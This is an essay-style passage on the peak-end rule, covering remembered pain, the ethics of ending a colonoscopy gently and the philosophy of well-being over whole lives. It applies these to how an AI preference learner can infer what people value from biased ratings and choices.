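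Averages may do so well partly because people keep a running score instead of consulting their memories afterwards. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (2026), Mason, Ward and colleagues showed people sequences of seven numbers, each standing for an amount of money. People who knew they would only have to recall the numbers remembered 61% of them. Those who might have to price the sequence instead remembered 50%, apparently because they were working out its value as the numbers appeared. But the experimenters had told everyone that a sequence was worth its average, so the result can't show that people in pain would average without being told to.

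A learner should therefore choose its model based on the kind of rating it has. If the rating was given within an hour of something intense, the learner should probably give extra weight to the peak and the end. The average is a safer starting point for ratings of an ordinary day or ratings given two months later. The learner should not assume in either case that the rating is a sum.

### Should the doctor prolong the pain?

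Kahneman described the dilemma in 1994. A doctor has just finished a colonoscopy, and the patient is in intense pain. Stopping now would bring instant relief but leave a lasting bad memory. Should the doctor ask the patient to accept more pain in order to remember the procedure less badly? Presumably nobody would agree at that moment, though many might later envy a friend whose doctor had prolonged the pain without asking.

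There are three different reasons to go ahead with the good ending. The patient's later judgment might have authority, so that a procedure she remembers as less bad was less bad, or at least counts as better for her. The memory might matter because she has to live with it. Or a better memory might make her more likely to come back for a useful test. Someone who gives either of the last two reasons values the good ending for its effects, while someone who gives the first need not mention effects and may think the patient is right to value a good ending for itself.

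Broome argues against prolonging the pain, and says that Kahneman could not bring himself to recommend it either. He rejects the claim that the patient's later rating is authoritative. If pain is bad in itself wherever it comes in an episode, a patient's misjudgment of how much she had can't make an extra minute of it good. A 2013 blog post on the dispute offers a comparison that helps his case. If the people you love secretly despised you, your life would be worse than you thought, even if you never found out. The post leaves open whether the same is true of mistakes about past suffering.

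In the best reply, Beardman argues that the preference for a better ending may not be a misjudgment. A patient might care about how an experience unfolds as well as how much it hurts. If so, Broome can't dismiss her preference just by pointing out that the longer procedure contains more pain, because she may already know that.

But the claim that patients hold such a value needs evidence, and the colonoscopy ratings don't provide it. Each patient rated the discomfort of one version of the procedure without knowing there was another. A patient who gave a rating of 4.4 instead of 4.9 hadn't said that she would accept extra pain for a gentler finish. Informed-preference theory would require her to compare minute-by-minute records of both versions and still prefer the longer one.

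Desire-satisfaction theory doesn't make the rating decisive either. During the procedure, the patient wants the camera out. Before and afterwards, she may care more about avoiding cancer or not dreading the next appointment. If all these desires count, we must weigh them against one another, and a discomfort score out of ten is weak evidence of how strong any of them is.

*Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* argues from pain science, and the clinical practice based on it, that the dilemma is not a pressing one for doctors. Better pain control would shrink the problem. But in the Ontario trial, peak pain still averaged about 8 out of 10, even though roughly nine in ten patients received some anaesthetic medication.

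Perrett also denies that the results pose a serious ethical dilemma, but allows that they may have surprising implications for our unreflective assumptions about pain. He seems right in many real cases, because doctors routinely cause pain for the sake of later benefits, and a milder ending could be another example. The hard case is when the ending does nothing except make the patient rate the procedure better afterwards. The doctor then has to decide whether that rating matters in itself, which medical knowledge can't settle.

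### When the extra pain pays for itself

The other two reasons don't require giving the later judgment any authority. They can justify the milder ending even to someone who thinks only experienced utility counts, as long as they count all the experiences that follow.

If the extra period lasts m minutes at an average pain of p, it adds m × p points of pain, where one point is again one minute at pain level 1. Three minutes at 1.7 add about 5 points.

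Take the memory first. Suppose the patient spends t minutes of her life thinking back to the procedure, and the milder ending makes each of them less unpleasant by d. The ending reduces her total suffering if

t × d > m × p

If d were 0.5, the same as the difference in the ratings, about ten minutes of remembering would be enough. That value is surely too high, since recalling a pain usually hurts much less than having it. If d were 0.05, she would have to think about her colonoscopy for an hour and 40 minutes. Some anxious patients may do that, but most presumably don't.

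People care about memories of pain, but only up to a point. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (2025), Shardlow, Lee and colleagues asked participants to compare one hour of painful treatment that they would remember with ten hours that they would permanently forget. Only 19 of 163 people preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment lay in the future, compared with 55 of 162 when it was already over. So for about a third of people, the memory of a past pain outweighed nine more hours of pain. But a doctor deciding whether to prolong a procedure is deciding about pain that is still to come, and in that case most people gave more weight to the pain than to the memory of it.

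The case for return visits has the same form. Let q be the increase in the patient's chance of returning and B the suffering that a return visit would prevent on average, minus the pain of the visit. The ending is worth adding if

q × B > m × p

With the trial's unadjusted difference of five percentage points, B has to be at least 100 points. The repeat colonoscopy would cause about 100 points of pain, so each visit has to prevent about 200. If one visit in a hundred catches a cancer in time, catching it has to spare the patient 20,000 points, or about three and a half days of pain at level 4. Treatment for advanced cancer can easily involve more than that, and this estimate leaves out the years of life she might gain.

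Even Broome's principle supports the ending here, because a few mild minutes now would prevent much more pain later. The case for the ending is weakest on q, because the unadjusted results are compatible with no effect. If q is zero, no benefit from screening, however large, can justify the extra minutes. B also varies from patient to patient. The ending seemed to have the most effect on people who had no previous colonoscopy and no abnormal findings, and some of them may have had little need to return.

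Even if the benefits outweigh the added pain, the doctor isn't entitled to act in secret. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025), Armitage accepts that the practice could benefit patients and save resources, though he describes the trial's return rates as significantly higher without mentioning that this was true only after adjustment. He objects that patients would consider added pain an important decision, so a doctor who hides it takes that decision away from them. Telling them might spoil the effect, much as knowing about a placebo can weaken it, but nobody has tested this. A doctor could at least ask before the procedure, when the patient is not yet in pain and can weigh a few extra minutes against the possible benefit.

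Armitage also rejects an appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts with foreseen bad effects if the person doesn't intend the harm as an end or as a means. He thinks the doctor intends the prolonged pain as a means to the better memory. That is debatable, because the doctor needs the last few minutes to be mild and would be glad if they didn't hurt at all, which is what Yen and colleagues were aiming for. Armitage's point that there are other ways to get patients to return is stronger, because it means the extra pain may be unnecessary.

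### What the rating leaves out

Suppose a hospital trains a preference learner on patients' ratings and lets it recommend how to end each procedure. The right recommendation depends on why the hospital cares about the ratings, but the ratings are the same whatever the reason.

| Patient | If her later judgment has authority | If the memory matters because she lives with it | If the aim is a useful return visit |
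|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether to return for a test she needs | Add the ending | Add it if she is likely to dwell on the procedure | Add it if it makes her likelier to return |
| Certain to return anyway | Add the ending | Add it if she is likely to dwell on the procedure | Stop |
| Will never need another colonoscopy | Add the ending | Add it if she is likely to dwell on the procedure | Stop |
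| Will forget everything because of a sedative | No later judgment to follow | Stop | Stop |

A learner that maximises the rating will recommend the ending in each of the first three cases. It will also do little to keep the ending short, because length barely affects the rating. If the hospital wants return visits, it should instead have the learner predict them directly and subtract a penalty for the added pain. The rating is then only weak evidence of whether the patient will come back, because she gives it on the day and may not decide about the next appointment for years.

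A learner given the reason could also look for something better than a longer procedure. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors be especially gentle at the end, which could improve the memory without adding time. Armitage points out that pain relief at the worst moment might do more than a milder ending, and would also reduce the patient's suffering. If the aim is a return visit, a reminder letter might work just as well and would cause no pain. But a learner given only the rating would have no basis for sending one, because a letter years later can't change a score the patient has already given.

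## Two lives with the same sum: when a good ending is something a person wants

The cold-water and colonoscopy studies give little evidence that anyone wanted a good ending for its own sake. The cold-water subjects mostly thought the longer trial had hurt less, and the colonoscopy patients never compared two endings. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) provides a better example by describing two lives. The first begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and leads through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The second begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, but disasters fill its middle years and it ends in misery. Velleman asks readers to imagine that both lives contain the same total of momentary well-being, meaning how well off the person is at each moment. He thinks most people would still consider the first life better.

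Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes a numerical version by the philosopher Larry Temkin that divides a life into five twenty-year stretches and gives each a level of well-being. In Temkin's variant, the declining life ends at 12 instead of 10.

| Life | Levels | Sum | Plain average | Peak-end (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 250 | 50 | 90 |
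| Declining | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Declining to 12 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 12 | 252 | 50.4 | 51 |

Someone who judges lives by the sum must rank the last of these lives highest, even though it gets worse from start to finish. The peak-end formula strongly favours the improving life, as most people supposedly do. This agreement may be a coincidence, or people may judge whole lives with the same habits that mislead them about cold water.

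Unlike the preference for the longer cold-water trial, the preference for the improving life can be satisfied without anyone suffering more. It also doesn't conflict with temporal monotonicity, since neither of Velleman's lives is the other with something added.

Velleman claims only that a reasonable person could think the improving life is better, whereas a theory that adds up moments rules this out in advance. He also argues that if well-being added up, a happy childhood would permanently raise the minimum well-being of the whole life. He thinks nobody reads the early chapters of a biography that way. This argument is less convincing, because many parents do think that nobody can take a happy childhood away from their child.

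### Same moments, different stories

Velleman borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which one politician succeeds late after years out of power, and another succeeds young and then loses power for good. Slote thinks the first is more fortunate because good things count for more when they come late in life. Velleman disagrees. Suppose a politician who knows nothing else about his life has to choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. Velleman suspects he wouldn't much care, but he would if he learned that the later success completed a long rise and the earlier one came just before a collapse.

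Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. An election victory can turn out to be the end of years of frustration or a brief piece of luck before a fall. The victory feels the same on the night either way, but contributes something different to the life as a whole.

He supports this with pairs of lives that go equally well at every moment. In one pair, a politician's years of struggle end when he wins either an election or the lottery. He is equally well off afterward in both cases, but the election win rewards his struggles, while the lottery win makes them irrelevant. In another pair, a person spends ten years in a troubled marriage and then becomes happy, either because the marriage matures or through a divorce and a quick, happy remarriage. The bad years are just as bad in both versions, but the person can see them as the foundation of the later happiness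 if the marriage survives, and may see them as wasted after a divorce.

These pairs are better evidence for Velleman's view than the improving and declining lives. Someone who prefers the improving life might be giving too much weight to how it ends. Giving too much weight to the ending can't explain a preference for the election over the lottery, because the two lives have the same levels of well-being in the same order.

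Velleman concludes that no formula can calculate the value of a life from the amounts of well-being in its moments, even if the formula takes their order into account. If he is right, neither the sum nor the peak-end score can measure that value. A preference learner would also need to know how events are related, such as whether a success came from the effort before it.

But his argument gives little support to the cold-water subjects' choice, because ninety seconds with a hand in cold water is more like a life with almost no story than like a political career. In a footnote, he allows that such a life, for example that of someone kept semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, would be only as good as the sum of its moments.

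### Five more pleasant years

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated whole lives after reading descriptions of them. One description was of a fictitious woman called Jen. According to LitCharts' guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Jen never married or had children, and was extremely happy until a car crash killed her instantly and painlessly. She died at 30 in some versions and at 60 in others. In further versions she lived five years longer, and those extra years were pleasant but less happy than the rest. The researchers asked readers how much total happiness she had experienced.

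Readers rated the total pleasure in Jen's life about the same whether she died at 30 or 60. Yet they judged her life less pleasurable and less desirable when it included five extra pleasant years at the end. Diener and his colleagues call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. They also found the reverse, which they named after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn. People rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years than if it ended abruptly.

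Both effects are what one would expect if people don't judge a life by adding up its years. Suppose an extremely happy year counts as 9 and a pleasant one as 6. For the woman who died at 30, five more pleasant years raise the sum from 270 to 300, but lower the average from 9 to about 8.6 and the peak-end score from 9 to 7.5. Moving those years to the middle of her life would leave the average at 8.6 but return the peak-end score to 9, so their position helps to show which of these two measures people use. In the studies, moderately intense years had less effect in the middle than at the end, which suggests that endings do get extra weight. *Questioning the End Effect* reproduces findings of this kind for experiences that people look back on, but argues that they result from other processes, not from the last moments counting for more simply because they are last.

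Jen's case is poor evidence that people share Velleman's view of lives. His two lives have equal sums, but the shorter version of Jen's life has a lower sum than the longer one. The extra years also change how pleasant her life is without changing its story. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* notes that most research on endings has this second limitation, because it varies how pleasant events are but not what they mean.

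The ratings of Jen's happiness also look like a mistake. Five pleasant years can't reduce her total happiness, though some readers may have rated how happy she typically was instead. The ratings of desirability could still express a value, but the researchers doubt that people would act on it. They observe that many who rate the short, wonderful life higher would surely choose to go on living if offered the extra years.

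Velleman thinks a person can rationally give up a few good weeks or months of life if dying earlier makes a better ending to their life story. But that is a judgment about one's own story, and a car crash at 30 seems unlikely to make a better ending. The experiment gives more reason to distrust quick ratings of lives than to think that people want good endings.

### How a wanted ending can be a benefit

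Desire-satisfaction theory offers a simpler defence of good endings than Velleman's, because it needs no account of what makes a good story:

1. A person's life goes better to the extent that it fulfils their desires about it.
2. Some people want their life, or an episode in it, to end well, and they want this in addition to wanting its moments to be good.
3. A life or episode that ends well fulfils this desire, and one with an equal sum and a bad ending doesn't.
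4. So, for these people, the one that ends well is better, if it does equally well by their other desires.

The phrase "about it" in step 1 comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Suppose you meet a sick stranger and strongly want him to recover. He does, but you never hear of it. Parfit finds it implausible that his recovery makes your life go better, so he considers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. A wish for one's life to end well is clearly about one's own life, so this theory counts it.

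The condition in step 4 is more problematic, because good endings often frustrate other desires. Whether the ending is still a benefit depends on how the theory combines desires, and Parfit distinguishes two ways. A summative theory counts all of a person's desires about their life, giving each fulfilled desire a positive number and each frustrated one a negative number, according to its strength. A global theory counts only desires about the whole of a life, or about some part of it considered as a whole, so it ignores local desires, such as wanting a particular minute to be less painful.

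Let G be what the ending contributes by fulfilling the person's wish for it, and L the net cost to their local desires. On a summative theory, the better ending is good for them only if

G > L

In Velleman's case, if the two lives also satisfy the person's local desires equally, L is zero, and even the slightest wish for an improving life is enough to favor it. In the longer cold-water trial, by contrast, the last half-minute adds 195 points of discomfort, using the round numbers from earlier. If the desire to take one's hand out is as strong as the discomfort, L is 195, and a mild liking for gentle endings won't outweigh it.

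A global theory doesn't count L, so a person who prefers the longer trial as a whole is better off with it, however much they want it to stop while it lasts. Therefore, only global desires clearly support good endings regardless of the sum.

Parfit prefers global theories mainly because of an imaginary case. Someone gets you addicted to a drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you can satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. A summative theory implies that the addiction is good for you, because it gives you one strong fulfilled desire after another. Most people would prefer not to be addicted, and a global theory implies that they are better off without the addiction.

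But Parfit also explains that it is safe to ignore the morning desires because you already considered them when forming your preference about the addiction. Most of the cold-water subjects had not considered the extra pain in this way, because they didn't realise that the longer trial contained more of it. Parfit's version of the theory counts what a person would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts. Without that condition, a global theory would support a choice based on a mistake.

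Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the distinction between local and global desires is clear enough for the theory to rely on. When you want this morning's injection, you are normally considering that injection as a whole, so the desire seems to count as global too. Endings raise the same difficulty. Someone can consider a cold-water trial as a whole part of their life, and can consider its last half-minute in the same way. If both preferences are global, they conflict, and anyone applying the theory still has to weigh G against L.

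Heathwood also thinks the addiction example fails. If you strongly want an injection, know you are getting it and keep wanting it throughout, you presumably enjoy it. The addiction is then much like a love of morning coffee, and he sees no reason why a weaker wish to be free of it should override all those satisfied desires. On this view, a mild preference for an improving life would not make up for many more bad days.

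Parfit's other argument is closer to the case of Jen. He imagines choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is always just barely worth living. A summative theory favours the second if it lasts long enough, but he would prefer the first. Heathwood replies with a sequence of lives, each twice as long as the last and about 95% as good in each year. Each step nearly doubles the total, and each new life seems preferable to the one before. Enough steps lead to a very long and rather dull life, which must then be better than the fifty superb years. Someone who prefers every step but rejects the result has inconsistent preferences, and it is hard to see how those could define what is good for them. The readers who rated Jen's life lower for its extra years had less reason to do so than Parfit had for his preference, since those years didn't make any of the earlier ones worse.

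This dispute also affects how much authority to give people's overall judgments of their lives. The Happier Lives Institute argues in an essay that theories that equate well-being with life satisfaction are equivalent to Parfit's global theory, and may be identical to it. If so, when people give too much weight to recent events in judging their lives, that is a problem for the theory as well as for the questionnaire, unless the theory requires the judgment to be informed.

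### When nobody wants the ending

Velleman does not think that desires explain why some lives are better than others. He returns to the troubled marriage and supposes that, all along, you wanted to start afresh with someone else as much as you wanted to save the marriage. Staying and leaving would then each fulfil one of these desires and frustrate the other. He still prefers the life in which your efforts save the marriage. The philosopher Peter Railton pointed out to him that you might also desire a life in which effort is rewarded. Velleman answers that such a life would be better for you even if you didn't want it.

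Dorsey contrasts O. J. Simpson, who went from football stardom to prison, with an invented opposite, J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Dorsey thinks that even if neither man has any desire about the overall direction of his life, that direction still matters to how well his life went, and that a theory based on desires can't explain why.

A desire theorist can accept this consequence. If Simpson doesn't care that his life went downhill, he still has plenty to regret about being in prison, and it isn't obvious that the decline is a further misfortune for him. Relying on people's desires also helps prevent a preference learner from imposing improving lives, based on a theory of good stories, on people who would prefer to enjoy themselves while young.

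### Three tests of an informed preference

Under informed-preference theory, actually wanting a good ending is not enough to make it good for someone. Parfit quotes Henry Sidgwick's early formulation, in which a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every option. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton proposed in 1986 that something is good for a person if an idealised version of them would want their actual self to want it.

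To apply this to endings, it helps to ask three questions.

We can test whether the preference rests on a false belief by correcting the belief and seeing whether the preference disappears. Showing that the person believes something false isn't enough, because the belief may play no part in the choice.

A choice between two episodes with the same total discomfort can show whether a person wants a gentle ending or only less pain. For example, the series 8-5-2 and 2-5-8 have the same sum, average and peak. Someone who only wants less pain should be indifferent between them, while someone who wants a gentle ending should choose the first.

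**Does the person still have the preference after considering every moment?** They need to see everything they would go through, including the parts they wouldn't remember, and imagine it vividly enough to grasp how the extra pain would feel.

The typical cold-water chooser does badly on all three. He chooses the longer trial because he falsely believes it hurt less, he seems to want less pain, and he would probably switch if he saw the two trials side by side.

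The person who wants an improving life does much better. The two lives contain equal sums of well-being by stipulation, so this person need not have a false belief about the amount, and can't be preferring a larger one. Someone who compares the lives stage by stage and judges the improving one better also passes the full-view test. The remaining doubt is whether people can really imagine that the sums are equal.

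Other people pass some tests and fail others:

| Person | False belief? | What they want | After a full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cold-water chooser | Yes, and the choice rests on it | Less pain | Probably switches |
| Someone who wants an improving life | No | The improvement itself | Keeps the preference |
| Someone who misjudges a trial's length but likes gentle endings | Yes, but the choice doesn't rest on it | The gentle ending | Keeps the preference |
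| Patient who accepts a milder ending to have a better memory | No | The memory | Keeps the preference |
| Someone who likes the idea of a gentle ending but hasn't imagined the extra pain | No | The gentle ending | Switches |

The question about what people want has a different purpose from the other two. Informed-preference theory can support both the patient who wants a better memory and the person who wants a gentle ending for its own sake. But a learner needs to distinguish them because a sedative that erases the memory removes only the patient's reason to accept the extra pain.

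Railton's version of the theory explains why a fully informed person can still choose something because of how they will remember it. An idealised adviser would know that the actual woman will forget most of the procedure and remember its end. The adviser might recommend the milder ending for her without thinking that it made the procedure itself better.

None of these tests is infallible. The result of the full-view test can depend on how the information is presented. Liersch and McKenzie got different judgments of the same discomfort when they replaced lists of numbers with bar charts, and a preference that changes with the format has hardly passed the test. Some strange preferences also survive full information. Parfit discusses a man, invented by John Rawls, who could do useful mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If he would still prefer this with all the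 facts in view, the theory implies that it is best for him. The same would follow for someone who knowingly wanted ten more minutes of pain for a gentler finish. Sidgwick thought such cases showed that desires must also be in harmony with reason, and he gave up the purely factual definition.

Velleman holds that people live their lives moment by moment and also view them as a whole, and that neither point of view overrides the other. So even if a person wants the ending that an extra minute of pain leads to, and that preference passes every test, the pain is still bad for her.

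### Is the shape already in the sum?

Hedonists can explain the appeal of an improving life while still holding that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare in its moments. Dorsey associates one such explanation with Fred Feldman. People usually grieve over what they have lost, so a decline tends to cause further unhappiness. On this view, readers who prefer the improving life are responding to that further unhappiness, and are not imagining two lives with equal sums.

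Velleman replies that people would explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve, not that retirement can be happier than childhood. That isn't decisive, because people are often wrong about the reasons for their preferences. Dorsey offers a cleaner test by supposing that Simpson never thinks about his former success and suffers only from being in prison. Dorsey still finds something good in Nospmis's life that is missing from Simpson's. Feldman could answer that this intuition was formed in ordinary cases, where losing success does hurt. But his explanation is harder to apply to the election and the lottery, where well-being rises by the same amount in both lives.

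A more general objection is that value is separable over time, meaning that a moment adds the same value to a life whatever happens at other moments. Ben Bradley, another hedonist, defends a view of this kind, and the third axiom of Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin has much the same effect. If the axiom is correct, rearranging a life can't improve it unless doing so changes how good the moments are.

Dorsey responds that a moment's value can depend on its relation to earlier and later events. For example, winning the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, is better for someone who worked towards it for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and happens to receive it. If the value of moments includes this benefit, it can add up to the value of the life. Dorsey's theory then ranks lives just as Velleman's does, and differs only in assigning the benefit to moments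 rather than to the life as a whole. John Broome has made a similar suggestion on behalf of the view that a life's value depends only on how good its separate times are. He suggests that the value of a relation between two events could belong to the times at which the events occur.

Antti Kauppinen, another defender of narrative value, holds that the right relations between the events of a life are valuable in themselves. Dorsey reports that Kauppinen assigns values to particular moments only with the whole life in view. Hersch and Weltman (2022) list both men among the philosophers who reject the view that lifetime well-being is simply an aggregate of momentary well-being. Including Dorsey is misleading, because his article takes no side on whether momentary well-being adds up to lifetime well-being. He argues that the importance of a life's shape can't settle that question.

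This means a preference learner may still be able to sum rewards, but it shouldn't score each moment without looking at the rest of the trajectory. It could give extra reward to a success that grows out of earlier effort, then add up the rewards as usual. It would have to recognise which successes those are, and it couldn't identify them from a person's daily happiness scores.

### Is it just a bias about time?

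According to the principle of temporal neutrality, the timing of a good thing makes no difference, in itself, to how much it contributes to a life. Sidgwick thought a rational person would care equally about all parts of their conscious life. A preference for upward trends seems to violate this principle, since it gives people a reason to postpone good things merely so that they come later.

Dorsey agrees that this would be implausible, and gives the example of two weekends. In the lost weekend, he watches football with a friend on Friday and has a great time, but drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. In the found weekend, he is hungover on Friday after drinking on Thursday, recovers slightly on Saturday and watches football happily on Sunday. The highs and lows are the same and the found weekend ends better, but Dorsey doesn't think it is a better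 weekend.

He says the same about two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine gradually turns the pleasure up and the other gradually turns it down, but the total is the same. If bare pleasure is all these lives contain, he can't see how the order could matter. He also doesn't think that John Riggins, a football star whose career peaked at 33, had a worse life than Jack McKeon, a baseball manager who won the World Series in his seventies, merely because Riggins peaked earlier.

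These examples count against Slote's view that later goods are worth more, and against the view of Joshua Glasgow and others that gains and losses of well-being are good or bad in themselves. Dorsey concludes that an upward slope in well-being is valuable only as a sign of something else, usually a successful long-term project. Someone who wants their work to succeed must want the success to come after the work, but this is no more a bias about time than wanting to read a novel's chapters in order.

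This reply preserves the case for the improving life but excludes most of the endings that a preference learner will encounter. The woman who prefers the coast because it ended with a glorious day and a good dinner is choosing something much like the found weekend. Dorsey's theory gives that ending no special value unless the trip led up to the dinner in some way that mattered to her. The cold-water trials resemble the pleasure machines even more closely.

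She can still appeal to her desires. If she considers the whole week and wants her holidays to finish well, that preference counts in favour of the coast on informed-preference theory, whether or not Dorsey shares it. The charge of time bias doesn't obviously defeat this. Parfit explains that such theories are based only on what people would prefer if they knew the facts, excluding any facts about value. Someone who knows that a good Sunday feels the same as a good Friday, and still wants the good day last, has made no factual mistake. To dismiss her preference, a critic has to add that reason requires neutrality about time. Sidgwick believed that it does, but he had already given up on defining a person's good by informed desire alone.

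### When the desire changes afterwards

People's desires about an episode also change over time. On Wednesday the woman on the coast wants the rain to stop, but on Sunday she is glad she came.

Parfit shows that being glad of a choice afterwards doesn't prove it was the better one. He imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. But if he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either. If never regretting an evening proved it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit therefore compares the preferences he would have in both cases, including how strong they are. If he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone out, then staying in was better.

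This solution brings back the peak-end rule when it is applied to holidays. The woman would be very glad of the coast but only mildly glad of the lake because she remembers the airport. How glad she is depends on what she remembers, so comparing her gladness about the two trips favours the one with the better peak and ending. To avoid this, the theory must be based on how glad she would be of each trip with the daily record in front of her.

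Heathwood describes a more extreme case. A billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career that don't interest you, and you can never go back. He also gives you a drug that will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you refused. Few people would consider the offer. Heathwood thinks the new life would still be better for you, although declining may not be irrational.

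An alternative is to judge every option by the desires a person has now. That would count against the new life, but also against a new dish that you have no wish to try and would love if you did. Oddly, if you accepted the billionaire's offer, the desires you have in the new life would become the standard, so the new life would become the better choice because you chose it.

A pleasant ending is much milder than the billionaire's drug, but it can also create the approval that later seems to justify it. A learner that counts only the later approval cannot distinguish satisfying a desire from creating one. Checking what the person wanted beforehand would help, though it would wrongly count against endings the person had never thought to want.

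Velleman's theory avoids part of this problem because he denies that later events can change how well off someone was at an earlier time. On his view, a good Sunday can't make her any better off on the rainy Wednesday, but it can change what Wednesday contributes to the week if she met her Sunday dinner companions because of the rain. If the dinner just happened to come last, it doesn't change what the wet days contribute.

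## Inferring rewards from people assumed to be biased

To correct for ending preferences, a preference learner has to separate what people value from the habits that distort their choices, and it may have only those choices as evidence. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to do this. It covers two ways people fall short of their own goals. One is false belief, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give immediate outcomes so much extra weight that they abandon their earlier plans. An outcome at delay d gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience.

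In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice walks to a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a doughnut shop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doughnut gives her 10 points at once and takes away 6 a moment later, while the café gives her 4 at once and 6 a moment later. With k at 1, when the shop is three steps away and the café five, the café looks slightly better (1.5 points to 1.3). At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 7 and the café only 2.8, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't predict this change. A sophisticated person with the same tastes predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

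The learner works backwards from the route. It starts with a large set of hypotheses about the person. Each hypothesis, θ, specifies how much she likes each restaurant, what she believes about them, how impatient she is, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how randomly she acts. The learner calculates how likely such a person would be to take the steps it observed, then applies Bayes' rule:

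P(θ | steps) ∝ P(steps | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the probability of the hypothesis before any observation. Evans and colleagues spread this probability evenly over a limited range of values. The learner finds the probability that she prefers the café by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses in which she does.

Allowing for bias can reverse the obvious conclusion about what someone prefers. In one test, a person went to a doughnut shop on two trips and took a detour to a café on a third. A learner that ignored discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. A learner that allowed for discounting gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

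That match is weaker than it looks, because a split of 27 people to 23 could easily be chance, and a share of people is a different kind of number from a probability. People's explanations are better evidence. The 120 people who already knew that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation for the stop at the doughnut shop. Another 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and the three most plausible kinds, out of four, were the same for them as for the learner. This suggests that the learner's assumptions about temptation match people's everyday ones, but those assumptions could be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards to test against.

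### What peak-end memory would require

Evans and colleagues did not model peak-end memory. In their model, Alice can be wrong about what she will want later, but she cannot misremember an earlier meal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) came closer in *Human irrationality* with the "extremal" bias, one of eight types of irrationality they simulated. Planners with this bias aim for the best single moment instead of the largest total reward, a rule that Chan and colleagues base on duration neglect. The rule gives the end no special weight, and it concerns planning, not memory.

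Adding peak-end memory to the Bayesian procedure would require each hypothesis to include a value for every kind of moment and a weight w for the peak relative to the end. The learner would also have to track the worst or best moment so far, since an episode's score depends on its history. And it would need to distinguish people who know about their memory bias from people who don't, much like the distinction between sophisticated and naive people. Someone who knows that her memory favours endings might check her diary before booking a holiday, and the learner should treat that booking differently from one based on memory alone.

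According to *Decision-making with distorted memory*, when an agent remembers options by their peaks, its behaviour over repeated choices depends crucially on how the most extreme experiences are distributed. These experiences can be rare, so a learner that had seen only a few ordinary episodes could easily misjudge their distribution.

The biggest difficulty is that a peak-end chooser's decisions contain little information about moments other than the peak and the end. If the five wet days of the coast holiday had been 7s instead of 4s, its peak-end score would still be 8.5, and the woman would be just as likely to book it. But its sum would be 52 instead of 37, which is above the lake's 45 rather than below it. Even a learner with exactly the right model of how she chooses could not tell from her booking whether to correct her choice.

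Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved a similar result about impatience. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. Suppose a learner knows exactly how a person discounts the future and has unlimited data on their behaviour. In nearly every environment of the kind Skalse and Abate study, several sets of rewards still fit that behaviour, and they lead to different plans if the learner discounts the future differently from the person. The theorem doesn't cover memory, but correcting for endings has the same structure, because the learner interprets choices by one rule and plans by another.

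According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), this kind of ambiguity disappears if, roughly, any change in the rewards that leaves the person's feedback the same also leaves the true totals the same. The wet days violate that condition. To correct for endings, a learner therefore needs other evidence about them, such as the spring-break students' answers to prompts during their trips, or other holidays on which it rained on the last day.

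If the learner does have the right model, biased people can be more informative than rational ones. Chan and colleagues found that all but one of the types of irrationality they tested let a learner infer rewards better than perfectly rational behaviour did, at least at some setting. In one of their driving examples, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed, but a short-sighted driver tries to overtake only if she cares about speed, so her mistake reveals what she wants. The learner often did well even when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, which suggests that a slightly wrong w might not matter much. But these were simulations, in which the researchers set the true rewards themselves and so knew what they were.

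### Why the same behaviour fits any reward

Nobody can look up a real person's true reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal it. They assume the learner knows what a person would do in every situation, which is more than it could ever know in practice. The learner must then find a reward and a choice procedure, which they call a planner, that together produce that behaviour. A planner is anything that takes a reward and returns a way of acting, so it includes all of the person's biases.

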